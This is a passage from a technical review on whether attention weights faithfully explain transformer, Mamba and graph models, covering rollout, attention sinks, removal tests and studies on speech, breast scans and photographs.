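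Other tests are too easy to pass. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes a deliberately wrong heat map for images, called Fake-CAM, that can outscore the best methods on existing removal tests. It also shows that retraining tests and plain removal tests rank the same methods differently.

Agreement between tests does not establish that they are reliable. *DocXEval* (2026) measured this agreement for models that interpret documents containing both text and images. Comprehensiveness-style scores, sufficiency and some related measures ranked explanation methods similarly, while infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the rest. But the tests that agree all remove or alter inputs and record the change in output, so they may share the same errors, just as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP agree because one builds on the other. Shanklin and colleagues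 rewrote eight published tests in a common mathematical form and argue that the idea of faithfulness alone does not determine which of them is right.

Another check is to train models on texts in which neither the words nor their positions carry any information about the label, as *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) does. An explanation method that still consistently favours certain words or positions is suspect, and a good faithfulness test should give it a low score. According to the paper, this is likely to be difficult for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because a model that relies on nothing in particular gives them little to detect. Attention would need careful interpretation, since a large weight on the first token may be a real feature of the model rather than a bias of the method.

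*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares explanations of vision transformers and convolutional networks, attributes much of the disagreement between studies to inconsistent settings, such as what replaces the removed pixels and how many are removed. It therefore uses the same settings for every model, which makes the results comparable but cannot show that the settings are right. For example, if every study had used a black image as the blank input on CLEVR-XAI, integrated gradients would have scored 0.27 each time.

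## What counts as "the attention" in a model with many layers, or with no softmax attention?

Most tests of attention need one score for each input token, so testing a transformer requires choosing how to combine its many heads. Neely and colleagues tested a combination of all the layers in DistilBERT, while Huang and Chan tested the last layer of Llama and Mistral. A result about "attention" in a transformer is therefore a result about one way of combining heads, and another way may rank the same tokens differently.

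### One layer, or an average

The simplest choice is the last layer, at the position from which the model reads its answer. In BERT this is a special classification marker, and in a language model it is the last token. Averaging over the H heads gives token j the score

sⱼ = (αⱼ⁽¹⁾ + αⱼ⁽²⁾ + … + αⱼ⁽ᴴ⁾) / H

By the last layer, though, the vector at position j no longer represents only token j. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured the consequences in a six-layer encoder that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" marker, recorded the effect on the prediction, and compared it with the attention from the classification marker to that word. The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 for the first layer, −0.11 for the third and 0.29 for the last.

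Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a token's own contribution to the vector at its position in BERT shrinks from layer to layer, but usually remains the largest single contribution. Highlighting word j because position j has a large attention weight is therefore often roughly right, but it leaves out the information that position j has taken in from other words.

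Another common choice is to average attention weights over all the layers as well as the heads. This average counts every head equally, whether it determines the answer or has no effect on it.

### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. The first, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. Let Aˡ be the matrix of weights in layer l, averaged over heads, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. A residual connection also carries each token's previous vector forward, so rollout mixes the weights half and half with the identity matrix I, in which every token attends only to itself. It then multiplies the layers together:

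Âˡ = ½Aˡ + ½I

rollout = Âᴸ × … × Â² × Â¹

Suppose a two-layer encoder reads "dull film" and the classifier uses the final vector for "film".

| | Weight on "dull" | Weight on "film" | "dull", with residual | "film", with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, row for "dull" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Layer 1, row for "film" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Layer 2, row for "film" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

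The word "dull" can reach the final vector by two routes. The route through its own position contributes 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the route through the position of "film" contributes 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36. Rollout adds them, giving 0.55 for "dull" and leaving 0.45 for "film". The last layer's weights alone give the opposite ranking, with 0.60 for "film" and 0.40 for "dull".

The half-and-half mixture is an assumption. Without the residual connection, the same multiplication would give "dull" 0.90. In a real model, the residual connection may carry much more or much less than half of the information, depending on the lengths of the vectors.

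The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow between the final vector and each word. The narrowest pipe limits each route, so "dull" gets 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65 and "film" gets 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.60. These scores need not add up to 1, because the method computes each one separately. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation needed for flow by 16 and for rollout by four.

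In the verb model's last layer, rollout and flow had correlations of 0.71 and 0.70 with the effect of replacing words, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, the only layer that attends directly to the words, reached 0.69, so combining six layers gained almost nothing over using that layer alone. On a DistilBERT model trained to judge sentiment, no version had a correlation above 0.14 with gradients.

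Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks that transform each vector between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how information would spread under an approximation, not of what happens to the model's vectors. Zhang and von Delft (2025), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, built a model that fits this approximation better. It classifies simulated snapshots of electrons on an 8 × 8 grid by temperature and by the number of electrons. Unlike ordinary language models, it has two attention layers that follow each other directly, with a single feed-forward network at the end. It performed almost as well as a version with a feed-forward network after each attention layer.

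Rollout also works poorly for text generators. In these models each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so Abnar and Zuidema warn that both of their methods will favour the start of the text. *AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on such a model, using questions whose answers appear in a passage. Rollout located the answers with an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which changes the attention to a token and measures the effect.

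### Three scores for one head

Kobayashi and colleagues, who found that BERT gives large weights to nearly empty vectors, proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

sⱼ = αⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖, where f(xⱼ) = (xⱼW_V + b_V)W_O

The matrix W_V and the vector b_V produce the value vector, and W_O converts it into the form that the head adds to the token's vector. This score measures the size of a token's contribution to the head's output, but not whether later layers use it. Attention times gradient, which failed the sign test by Liu and colleagues far less often than attention alone, does take the later layers into account. If y is the model's score for its answer, then

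sⱼ = αⱼ × ∂y/∂αⱼ

The three-token head with the nearly empty start marker shows how much the choice matters. Suppose W_O leaves its input unchanged, and the later layers use only the second number in the head's output, with y rising by 1 for each unit. The gradient of y with respect to each attention weight is then the second number in that token's value vector.

| Token | Value vector | Weight | Weight × length | Weight × gradient |
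|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | (0.2, 0) | **0.70** | 0.14 | 0 |
| "dull" | (4, 1) | 0.20 | **0.82** | 0.20 |
| "film" | (1, 3) | 0.10 | 0.32 | **0.30** |

Each score ranks a different token first, and none of the scores is wrong. "Dull" contributes most to the head's output, but most of its contribution lies in a direction that the later layers do not use. Showing that a token influenced the answer requires the last column or an experiment that changes the token.

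To use gradients across many layers, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined them with relevance scores that they propagated backwards from the answer. A simpler version, from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, uses the attention weights themselves. It starts with the identity matrix, R = I, and updates R at each layer:

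Gˡ = average over heads of max(0, Aˡ ⊙ ∂y/∂Aˡ)

R ← R + GˡR

The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its own gradient. Setting negative products to zero discards tokens that counted against the answer. Unlike rollout, which gives the same map for every answer, this method can produce different maps for "dog" and "cat" from the same photograph.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, compared three kinds of map on a small vision transformer. They masked pixels in ImageNet photographs, starting with the most important according to each map, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The average over layers scored 20.7, rollout 20.6 and the 2020 method 15.4. Rollout's extra arithmetic barely improved on averaging here, but the 2020 method's gradients and relevance scores helped.

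### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same output when the text is long. The smallest case has three tokens, whose value vectors here are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Another set | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
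| Effective attention | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 2.0 |
| Efficient attention | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.0 |

Brunner and colleagues' remedy, effective attention, subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. Both sets of weights then reduce to the same numbers, which may be negative and need not sum to 1. Naim and Asher's efficient attention also requires the result to sum to 1. In this example, one method ranks token 3 first, although neither set of weights does, and the other ranks all three tokens equally. The output alone doesn't determine a ranking, so the ranking depends on which projection the method uses.

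In BERT, whose value vectors have 64 numbers, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens. Brunner and colleagues tested texts of up to 128 tokens and found that, past 64, the correlation between the two fell as the texts grew longer. The peak in raw attention on BERT's separator markers in the middle layers was absent from effective attention.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that this proof ignores how a head produces its weights. The weights come from dot products of queries and keys, and short keys limit which patterns of weights are possible. If we hold the keys fixed, for example, a query with 64 numbers controls an output with 64 numbers, so in general there is no continuous range of queries that leaves the output unchanged. Bhardwaj and colleagues still conclude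 that the weights are not guaranteed to be unique. They recommend shorter keys or longer value vectors, and report that such models did as well as ordinary ones on ten text-classification datasets.

Anyone searching for alternative weights therefore has to show both that the head could have produced them and that they are far from the original weights.

Erasure at the attention layer can still distinguish two such patterns. If we erase token 1 in the example and rescale the other weights, the output rises from 2.0 to 2.25 under the first set of weights and to 2.67 under the second. Two patterns that produce the same output can therefore produce different outputs once a token's contribution is removed, and many people want an explanation to show the effect of that removal.

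### When the first token takes most of the weight

Attention sinks cause a different problem. The first token sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention. The usual explanation, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a head with nothing relevant to attend to puts its surplus weight on a token that is always present.

A nearly empty sink, like the start marker, still controls how much the other tokens contribute. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives the formula, in which α₀ is the sink's weight:

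output ≈ (1 − α₀) × (weighted sum of the other tokens, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1)

This complicates the shuffling test. In the three-token head, swapping the weights of the start marker and "dull" makes the output vector 2.7 times as long, mostly because the surplus weight now falls on a vector of ordinary length. A large change after shuffling may therefore show only that the model relies on a token that absorbs surplus weight. A fairer test would leave the sink's weight unchanged and shuffle the others.

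Rollout makes the distortion worse. Suppose every later token gives half its attention to the first token in each of 12 layers. After mixing in the residual connection, a quarter of the remaining score moves to the first token at every layer. None moves back, because in a text generator the first token can attend only to itself. After 12 layers, all the other tokens together have 0.75¹², or about 3%, of the score.

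Removing the first token may not remove the sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that deleting the start marker made the model form a new sink, within two layers, on whichever token came first. A removal test that begins with the highest-ranked token would delete the marker and turn an ordinary word into the sink. Keeping the marker and ranking only the other tokens avoids this.

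Sinks also vary between heads, so no single correction suits a whole model. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) counts sinks using a threshold of 30% of a head's attention. Some sinks may not be empty, since *BOS Summary* (2026) describes recent work in which the sink holds information about the whole input and affects the text the model writes.

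### Moving attention in four language models

The intervention study *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, from July 2026, moved attention in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two sizes of Llama 3.2 to see whether behaviour would follow. The hypothesis was that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information across a sentence, so that more attention to them should help. The researchers added a constant δ to the score of every such token in every head before the softmax:

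weights = softmax(q · kⱼ/√d + δ), with δ added only for these tokens

With δ = 2, average attention to these tokens rose in relative terms by 16% in OPT (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in the smaller Llama (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). These increases are modest, given that adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by about 7.4 before rescaling. In a single head, an increase this small would mean that the favoured tokens already held roughly 80% of the attention.

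GPT-2 and the smaller Llama did not improve significantly. OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones. The larger Llama got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds.

The researchers conclude that average attention mostly describes a computation without controlling it. Their evidence is incomplete because they confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. The experiment also tested whether more attention to one class of words would help, which is a narrower question than whether attention affects the output. The results are still evidence against inferring from strong attention to commas that strengthening it would improve the model.

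A second experiment tested whether models whose attention fades faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each trial contained four invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right one above the other three, which would happen by chance about 25% of the time.

| Model | Fall in attention, distance 5 to 80 | Success at distance 10 | Success at distance 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
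| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

At distance 80, the models rank exactly as they would if fading attention predicted poor retrieval, although according to the study these results contradict that link. Three models that differ in many other ways are not enough to show whether the link holds. There is better evidence against it within each of the two larger models, where retrieval success rose with distance while attention fell, but the spacing between the facts changed too.

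### Learning which heads to trust

All the formulas so far fix in advance how much each head counts. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn it from erasure results instead. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the length of a field goal, one head in layer 19 attended to the three field-goal distances in the passage, while other heads attended to unrelated words. Their method gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a part of the input by

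s = sum over all layers l and heads h of θₗₕ × (attention from the response to that part in head h of layer l)

To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and, 32 times for each, hid a random half of the tokens by blocking attention to them in every layer. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how likely the model was to write the same response. This takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times, but the coefficients then work for any new text.

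They tested the method on 400 unseen examples from each of several datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model. One measure was the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring parts. The other was the rank correlation between the response's probability after random removals and the total score of the parts that remained. The learned scores beat gradients and the plain average of all heads on both measures, and the plain average did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. The learned scores roughly matched a method that runs dozens of new erasures for every text. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions did about as well as those learned from the task itself.

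This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which parts of a text affect a response, even in a model where the usual average is misleading. It doesn't show that an ordinary heat map is reliable, because most of the improvement comes from knowing which heads to ignore, and that was learned only from the erasures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used erasure for both training and testing, so their results share its limits. For example, the score is a sum, so it can't represent a review in which either "dull" or "tedious" would be enough on its own.

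### Shared keys, sparse attention and linear attention

In some newer designs, query heads share keys and values. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, has 32 query heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Each query head still has its own softmax weights, which researchers can shuffle or erase as they would in older designs. But if they alter a key or value vector, they change four heads at once and can't attribute the effect to one of them.

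Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the others. A weight of zero may therefore reflect the design rather than the token's relevance, and a forbidden token may still have an influence through an intermediate one. Shuffles and uniform baselines should stay within the permitted tokens. Rollout may not work at all. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* used it for an ordinary vision transformer but not for Swin-Tiny, which attends within small windows and progressively merges patches, so the attention matrices of different layers can't be multiplied directly, as rollout requires.

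Linear attention replaces the exponential in the softmax with a product of two transformed vectors, which lets the model keep running totals instead of comparing every pair of tokens:

αᵢⱼ = φ(qᵢ) · φ(kⱼ) / [φ(qᵢ) · φ(k₁) + φ(qᵢ) · φ(k₂) + …]

The model never computes these weights, but a researcher can work them out afterwards. They are attention weights in the usual sense only if φ never produces negative numbers and the model keeps the denominator, which some versions omit.

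### State-space models

Mamba, the best-known of the recent state-space models, has no queries, keys or softmax. It reads tokens in order and keeps a running state h, which it updates with numbers that depend on the current token:

hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Ali and colleagues expanded this recurrence and showed that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, with coefficients

αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ × Āᵢ × Āᵢ₋₁ × … × Āⱼ₊₁ × B̄ⱼ

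Suppose the state is a single number, Ā is 0.5 at every step, C₃ is 1, and B̄ is 4, 1 and −1 for three successive tokens. The coefficients for the third output are 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1, then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and finally −1. They add up to 0.5 rather than 1, and one is negative, so they are not attention weights. A heat map of their sizes would hide the negative sign. A small vision version of Mamba also has far more matrices of coefficients, one for each of the 384 channels in a layer, while a comparable transformer has three heads per layer.

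A Mamba layer also contains a short convolution, which blends neighbouring tokens, and a gate, which scales the result. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) includes both in the matrix and derives similar matrices for other designs, RWKV and Griffin. The table shows how including the convolution and gate changed the pixel-masking scores for one vision model. Lower scores are better when the most important pixels are masked first, and higher scores are better when the least important are masked first.

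| Kind of map | Recurrence only: most important first | Recurrence only: least important first | Whole layer: most important first | Whole layer: least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over layers | 17.3 | 34.0 | 13.3 | 47.7 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 41.9 | 12.8 | 50.0 |
| With gradients | 16.6 | 39.6 | 11.4 | 51.3 |

The fuller matrix did better in every comparison, and the model was the same throughout. A poor result for "Mamba's attention" may therefore only mean that the matrix left out part of the layer. As Ali and colleagues warn, the scores shouldn't be used to argue that Mamba is easier to explain than a transformer. They suggest that their Mamba model may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches.

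Even the fuller matrix reproduces the layer's output only for the input it was computed from. Deleting a token changes the coefficients for the remaining tokens, as it does the attention weights in a transformer. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that few studies have examined explanations of Mamba thoroughly, and that its activation function, recurrence and gate each cause difficulties for existing methods.

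The tests carry over to these designs as follows.

| Design | Shuffling or replacing weights | Erasing one weight | Removing inputs and planted clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared keys | works for each query head | works for each query head | works |
| Sparse attention | only among permitted tokens | works | works |
| Linear attention | works on reconstructed weights | works on reconstructed weights | works |
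| Mamba | needs new rules | works, but without rescaling | works |

Mamba needs new rules because its coefficients can be negative, which leaves Jensen-Shannon divergence undefined, and have no fixed total. Without a fixed total, equal coefficients would also make a poor baseline. A better baseline would hold Ā, B̄ and C constant across texts. Ali and colleagues show that several earlier state-space models already used the same mixing pattern for every input. Comparing Mamba with this baseline would show how much a task depends on coefficients that vary with the text, as fixing the heads did for transformers.

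## Do findings from text carry over to images, speech, graphs and health records?

Most of the tests so far used text, where the parts of the input are words and some models have a mask token to stand in for a missing word. Other kinds of data often have no natural way to mark a part as missing. A black square in a medical scan is itself a feature the model can respond to, and zero can be a real laboratory result. To adapt a removal test, researchers must choose what counts as one part of the input, what to replace it with and what to compare the result with. The table lists these choices for the main experiments in this section.

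| Data | What the researchers removed | What they put in its place | What they compared attention with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | one layer of a speech encoder | zeros | no other ranking |
| Breast scans | image patches | extreme or minimum brightness, or nothing (they blocked attention to the patch) | random order, gradient methods |
| Photographs treated as graphs | image regions | zeros | random order, reverse order |
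| Citation networks | one link | a score of 0 before the softmax | random scores, a corrected attention score |
| Intensive-care records | three variables | nothing (they set the weights to zero and rescaled the rest) | the three least attended variables |

### Fake speech

Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, tested attention in MOSAIC, a detector that protects voice-recognition systems from impostors. Some impostors use synthetic speech, which a computer generates or converts from another voice. Others replay a recording of the real speaker. MOSAIC handles both attacks, so any difference between the two results can't come from the architecture.

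MOSAIC passes each recording through WavLM-Large, a pre-trained speech encoder, and summarises 13 of the encoder's layers as one vector each. It also measures 152 acoustic features that may indicate a fake, such as irregularities in the timing of the vocal folds. It forms six queries from these features, and each query attends over the 13 layers. The resulting 6 × 13 grid of attention weights shows which layers the model draws on, but not which moments or frequencies in the recording mattered. The classifier receives the attention output and a plain average of the 13 vectors.

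To test the map, Won replaced each layer's vector in turn with zeros in the attention calculation, but kept it in the plain average, and measured the change in the equal error rate. This is the rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine recordings. Won then computed the rank correlation between a layer's attention weight and the rise in error when its vector was zeroed. The test set for each attack included 2,000 genuine recordings, but each correlation has only 13 data points, one per layer.

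| | Synthetic speech | Replayed speech |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, full model | 2.19% | 2.00% |
| Equal error rate without the attention branch | 1.52% | 2.76% |
| Correlation between attention and damage | −0.28 (p = 0.35) | +0.62 (p = 0.03) |

Won concludes that the map is faithful for replayed speech, but that there are no grounds for calling it faithful for synthetic speech. Yet the average maps barely changed across 200 random resamplings of the recordings. Their mean rank correlation with one another was 0.993, and the same cell always had the largest weight. This stability is not evidence of faithfulness, because averaging over thousands of recordings will make almost any pattern in the weights look stable. The resampling also kept the trained model fixed, and Won trained with only one random seed, so the study did not test whether retraining would change the maps, as it did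 in several of the text experiments.

With only thirteen data points, the usual approximation gives wide 95% intervals: about 0.1 to 0.87 for the replay correlation and about −0.7 to 0.3 for synthetic speech. Even these are probably too narrow, because neighbouring layers hold similar information and are not independent data points. Attention was strongest on layers 6 to 8 and faded towards the upper layers, so any kind of damage that also fades with depth would produce a positive correlation.

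The synthetic speech result has another possible explanation. Removing the whole attention branch made the detector better at catching synthetic speech, so the branch was doing harm. If attention correctly identified the layers with the most influence on that branch, removing those layers might lower the error the most, which would make the correlation negative. Error rises only when the removed layer was helping, but a harmful layer also has influence. Liu and colleagues' sign test raised the same problem for text. A fairer test would measure how far the detector's output moved in either direction.

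Won acknowledges that the test is blunt. Neighbouring layers can make up for a missing one, so removing a single layer understates its importance, and the experiment can't show whether the attention or the test was at fault on synthetic speech. Replacing a layer with zeros also leaves it in the attention calculation. According to the published formula, a key made of zeros gets a score of 0, which the softmax turns into a positive weight, so the missing layer acts like an empty attention sink and takes weight from the other layers. Serrano and Smith avoided this in their text classifiers by setting the weight itself to zero and rescaling the others.

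MOSAIC needed the attention branch to detect replay attacks but not synthetic speech. This still fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument about text, that attention can't explain much in a task that doesn't need it, but two attacks on one model are too few to establish a rule. Overall, MOSAIC hardly needed the branch. Its error on a separate test set that Won used during development was 1.58%, compared with 1.40% for the speech encoder alone.

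### What to put in place of an image patch

Most image tests use one of two curves. In a deletion test, researchers remove the highest-ranked patches first and plot the model's confidence. A smaller area under the curve is better, as in the pixel-masking tests of Mamba. In an insertion test, they start from an empty image and restore the highest-ranked patches first, and a larger area is better.

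The value that replaces deleted input can determine the outcome of a deletion test. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches in four ways, three of which replaced the patch with a uniform brightness: one far darker than anything in the data, one far brighter, and one equal to the darkest value in that scan. The fourth blocked attention to the patch throughout the model, so no replacement was needed.

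| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Far too dark | Darkest value in the scan | Far too bright | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine the model's internal features with the gradients of one class. Gradient attention rollout traces attention through the layers, like ordinary rollout, but also uses those gradients. With very dark patches, even random removal brought the area down to 0.355, close to the one third expected from guessing among three classes. No method could do much better than that, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than chance. Grad-CAM beat random order by 0.008 with very dark patches and by 0.176 with blocked attention. Someone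 who tested only with dark patches might have concluded that every explanation of this model was worthless.

Poolpol and colleagues chose blocked attention for their main comparison, which included two maps made from attention weights alone. A scan is a stack of slices, so they multiplied each slice's map by a second transformer's attention to that slice.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
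|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Gradient attention rollout, one class | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Grad-CAM, one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Gradient attention rollout, averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |

Attention clearly beat random order on deletion. Its lead on insertion is less certain because the 95% intervals overlap (0.524 to 0.601 for last-layer attention and 0.471 to 0.539 for random order). It did much worse than the best gradient methods, but they had the advantage of producing a separate map for each class. Attention gives the same map whether a doctor asks why a scan looks malignant or why it doesn't look benign. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient maps over the three classes, gradient attention rollout did about as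 well as plain attention on deletion, and Grad-CAM did worse.

In this model, attention was therefore a reasonable guide to which patches affected the output in general. A doctor who wants to know why the model classified a scan as malignant would do better with a method that takes the class into account. The experiment used only 116 test scans, and the model classified only 57% of them correctly. Poolpol and colleagues point out that an explanation can be faithful to a poor model, but they do not know whether the ranking of methods would hold for a better one.

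The ranking was different in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, which reports deletion scores for a small vision transformer of 0.221 for rollout, 0.480 for random order and 0.492 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM, one of the two best methods on breast scans, was no better than random order here. This may be partly because the study applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer. When a transformer classifies an image from a single marker's vector, the patch vectors that leave the last layer don't affect the answer, so their gradients are zero.

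Rollout also lost its advantage on MVTec, another collection of industrial images. Attention in the last layer did worst and rollout did somewhat better, but both lost to RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of the image and records how the output responds. Neither attention nor gradients consistently perform best on vision transformers, even among images of the same general kind.

The label "attention-based" can confuse such comparisons further. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) compares ten methods and classes four as attention-based. One of the four, the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues, multiplies attention weights by gradients. If such a method does well, its success may be due more to the gradients than to the attention.

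### Attempts to make image maps more faithful

In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to make a model produce more reliable attention maps. They add random noise to an image, clean it with a diffusion model (a kind of image generator that works by removing noise), and give the cleaned image to the vision transformer. They call the transformer's attention faithful if small changes to the original image leave both the top-ranked patches and the prediction nearly unchanged.

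Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the work and confirmed the general trend that cleaning makes explanations more stable when an attacker alters the image. But they argue that the definition describes robustness more than faithfulness. They are right, because a map that always highlighted the middle of the image would perfectly meet the requirement for stable top-ranked patches, whatever the model used. They also found a counterexample to one of the original theorems and proved a corrected version.

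In one test, an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range to mislead the model. The explanation was then compared with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The table shows the share of pixels on which the two agreed.

| Explanation | ViT, no cleaning | ViT, cleaned | DeiT, no cleaning | DeiT, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
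| Attention rollout | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Transformer attribution (uses gradients) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Cleaning helped attention slightly on one vision transformer and made it slightly worse on the other. But agreement with an object's outline measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a model recognises a cow partly by the grass around it, a faithful map would include some of the grass.

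Kurek and colleagues also ran a removal test on 4,000 ImageNet photographs. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels, starting with either the most or the least important, and measured accuracy. The methods ranked in the same order as in the original study, though the exact values differed. In the outline test, many of the original scores were higher than theirs. For raw attention, the overlap with the outline was 0.54 in the original and 0.43 in the replication. The original took raw attention from the first layer and the replication took it from the last, but that can't fully explain the lower scores, because Grad-CAM's overlap also dropped, from 0.58 to 0.42. Cleaning increased the running time more than tenfold in some cases.

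In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep their heat maps on the object, using outlines supplied with the training images. They tested the maps by setting the highest-ranked pixels to zero (deletion) or restoring them to an image of zeros (insertion). Across six architectures and three datasets, the area under the deletion curve was 39% lower, and the area under the insertion curve 35.3% higher, than for models trained on rougher regions suggested by another AI model.

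These results provide almost no evidence about attention weights. Hundal and colleagues use "attention" to mean a Grad-CAM heat map, and three of their six architectures are convolutional networks. They also compare differently trained models, and Edin and colleagues showed that raw removal scores favour a model that relies on few inputs. The training was meant to make models concentrate on the object, so much of the 39% could have come from changing which inputs the models use, without making the maps any more accurate.

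### Photographs as graphs of regions

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as papers joined by citations. A graph attention network updates each node's vector with a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, so each attention weight belongs to a link.

In *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs*, Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans (2026) use such a network to classify photographs into 24 types of composition, such as perspective or a single centred shape. Their model divides each photograph into seven regions and treats each one as a node, represented by a vector. They replaced the vectors with zeros one after another, from the region with the highest total attention to the lowest, without changing the number of nodes. For comparison, they repeated this from lowest to highest and in three random orders.

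The published formula adds up the weights that a region assigns to the others. In a standard graph attention layer, those weights total 1 for every region, so the totals could not rank the regions. The ranking presumably uses the weights that each region receives from the others.

Removing the region with the most attention lowered the model's confidence in its chosen categories by 0.180, compared with 0.037 for a random region. The effect is stronger than this fivefold difference suggests, because a random choice picks the top region one time in seven, and those cases contribute about 0.026 of the 0.037. The other six regions must have lowered confidence by an average of only about 0.013. Averaged over the whole removal process, confidence was 0.145 lower than with random ordering when the most attended regions were removed first, and 0.104 higher when the least attended were removed first.

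Behrad and colleagues also tried keeping only three regions. The model's F1 score was 80% with all seven, 74% with the three most attended and 37% with the three least attended. They did not report a score for three random regions.

These tests show that the regions with high attention were important, but not that they were important because of the attention. The model's final layers receive the region vectors directly as well as through the graph network, so setting a vector to zero removes the region from both routes. Attention weights might also be higher for large regions, or for regions with long vectors. Ranking the regions by size instead of by attention would have been an easy check.

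The same design produced a nearly uniform, and therefore useless, attention map on a related task, when Behrad and colleagues trained it to predict how highly people had rated the composition of paintings. They suggest that an overall score depends on properties such as colour and contrast, while a category depends on how particular regions relate. The weights also became nearly uniform on photographs when the team added a large image encoder and trained it together with the graph network, apparently because the encoder's output was then enough for the classifier.

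### Links with known answers

In a graph network with several layers, a link far from a given node can affect it only through other links. Researchers have often ignored this and averaged each link's attention over the layers. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies a link's weight by the later weights on each path to the node, then adds up the products.

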